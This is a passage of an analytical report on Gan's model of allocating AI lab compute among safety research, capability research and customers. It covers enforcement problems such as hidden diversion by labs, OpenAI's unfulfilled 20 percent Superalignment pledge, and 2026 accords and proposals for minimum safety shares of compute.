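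Gan compares the two sources by how much risk each removes for a given loss of services to customers. The next table shows this comparison, in the model's units, for one extra percentage point of compute when safety already gets 14.8 percent and customers get 35.2 percent.

| Where the extra point comes from | Risk removed | Services lost | Risk removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
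| Capability research, if customers can later use the compute it frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than moving it from customers, but it can also hurt customers more because it delays the AI's completion. Once the AI is finished, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share rises to 95 percent, and delay postpones that increase. If they can use no more than before, delay hurts them little. The two sources are equally good when customers would get 63.5 percent of the compute after completion. If customers would get more than that, the extra compute for safety should come from their share, and otherwise it should come from capability research.

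The threshold is sensitive to assumptions that are hard to test. Gan values services at the square root of their quantity, which is a power of 0.5. With a power of 0.75, the value of each additional service would fall more slowly, the threshold would be 42.9 percent, and the compute for extra safety should come from customers in both cases. With a power of 0.25, it should always come from capability research. It should also come from capability research in both cases if that research uses more than 64 percent of the lab's compute at the start. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute for extra safety from capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share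 may be below 64 percent.

### Spending safety compute early

Gan's other main result is that a lab should do most of its extra safety research early. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all of the later danger. Diverting a given share of compute from customers also takes away less service early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. In the baseline model, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month. An exception requires the productivity of safety research to increase at least threefold over the whole period as AI improves.

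The next table shows how much spending early achieves. In each case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the 18 months, and capability research keeps its 50 percent share.

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 5% | 75.0 |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7 |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1 |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% halfway through | 51.0 |

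This is the paper's main result, a fall from 75 to 51 percent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the figure only slightly further, to 50.1 percent at best.

The starting risk of 75 percent and the length of 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 75 percent is not Gan's estimate of the risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent.

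Gan also assumes that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If it were only a quarter as productive and the dangers were otherwise the same, the starting risk would be 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 96.8 percent. Another assumption is that the danger ends when the AI is finished. If the danger continued at full strength, the same safety share would lower the probability of catastrophe from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. The argument for acting early may still hold under such changes, but the benefit would be much smaller.

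### If the regulator cannot enforce the split

In Gan's model, the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the rule, and the lab has no aims of its own. A funder that gives compute to a competing lab can do neither, and the lab has its own aims. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, illustrates how strongly competition pushes labs toward capability research. When three labs each choose how much compute to put into that research, they finish in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69 months.

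Suppose the regulator orders the constant rule, which moves 9.8 percent of all compute from customers to safety, but the lab secretly uses some of the moved compute for capability research. The paper does not consider this case, but solving Gan's equations for it gives the following results.

| Part of the extra safety compute that goes to capability research | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|
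| None | 58 |
| Half | 67 |
| All | 77 |

If the lab diverts all the compute, it finishes about a month earlier, and the risk is higher than without the rule. A regulator may well face this outcome if it can tell training from inference (running a finished model) but not safety research from capability research. It could then confirm that customers gave up compute, but not what the lab did with it.

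A rule that reserves compute for customers is easier to enforce, because outsiders can tell customer use from research better than they can tell safety research from capability research. The rule limits how much compute the lab can put into capability research, though it does not guarantee more safety research. A regulator with weak inspection powers might therefore take compute from research even where Gan's threshold favours taking it from customers.

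Hidden diversion is different from genuine safety research that happens to advance capabilities. In Gan's example of the latter, each unit of safety compute speeds up progress a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the risk is then 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without this side effect. The side effect adds little risk here because the lab still does all the safety work.

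### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known promise of compute for safety shows that much can go wrong before anyone inspects a chip. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller amount from the company's normal budget. Managers reviewed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews, even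 though it was far below the promised level.

The sources were anonymous. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but another said the problems had existed from the start. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which supports the general account but not a particular figure. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of other reporting. It is unclear whether that is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later.

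OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism in a public post. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes, and described an approach with more testing of the models OpenAI was developing. As Kahn reports it, they did not say in the post how much compute the team had received.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. Because the promise ran until 2027 and allowed for late delivery, an outsider could not have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it, even though OpenAI was unlikely to keep it once the team no longer existed.

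The phrase "to date" also made the promise smaller than many people assumed. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled that amount every year. The promise would cover 20 units, or 1.25 percent of the 1,600 units OpenAI would have four years later. If it spread the 20 units over four years, the share would be even smaller.

A funder that wants a similar promise from a lab should state it in chip-hours per quarter and specify which team or type of work will receive them, who will count them, and what the lab owes if it falls short. The lab could still relabel other research as safety work, but it could no longer postpone delivery without anyone noticing. A funder that supplies the compute itself can release it quarter by quarter and stop if the lab cuts its own contribution.

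### What the rules and promises of 2026 would reveal

Companies and governments made several new commitments in 2026, but few of them concern how labs use compute. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, agreeing to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams would make sure that the controls worked, independent auditors would assess them, and a board committee would oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. As Gan points out, it sets aside no compute for safety research, so a company could fully comply while ending its safety research.

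Labs have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with access to staff and internal systems could learn far more than a visiting accountant, including whether a safety team was getting its chips. But these commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who came to test models for dangerous abilities might never see records of the lab's compute use.

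Illinois's audit law, unlike the accord, can force a company to accept an audit. Its value to a safety funder would depend on what auditors have to examine, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without asking how it divides its chips. The federal government discussed regulating advanced models with the main AI companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government has not published the resulting framework, so a funder cannot rely on the framework to learn about a lab's use of compute.

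The most useful disclosure so far may be the registration statement Anthropic filed to sell shares. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents. The filing gives an upper limit on the share of compute spending that serves paying customers, but it does not separate spending on safety research from spending on capability research.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Does it cover the use of compute? |
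|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise | No | Yes, but without a clear way to measure it |
| White House accord | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Only if they can see the records |
| Anthropic's registration statement | Yes, under securities law | Partly: paying customers against everything else |
| Minimum shares for safety | Only if a government adopts them | Yes |

The most far-reaching proposals set minimum shares of a lab's budget or compute for particular uses. Gan cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for labs to put at least a third of their research budgets into safety and ethical use. The think tank IFP has proposed moving compute from risky automated research to safety work or customers once AI passes certain thresholds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the US government require labs to use at least 70 percent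 of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, so it would instead have auditors check whether the lab publishes the results and code from its safety compute. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Gan's companion paper supports the general idea. In its model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would choose jointly, whereas monitoring the amount of safety compute does not make any finding public.

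If a lab has to publish its safety experiments, it may refuse to use its best models and code in them, and people may then learn little from the research about the most dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals how a model is built. It would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if labs used it all for capability research, and raise it towards 25 percent only if the system worked. Even then, it expects the safety compute to advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of the lab's compute for capability research would.

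A lab could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits. Auditors could check this more easily, because they could confirm that the non-profits received the compute without judging the lab's own research. But the lab could still cut the safety work it would have done itself.
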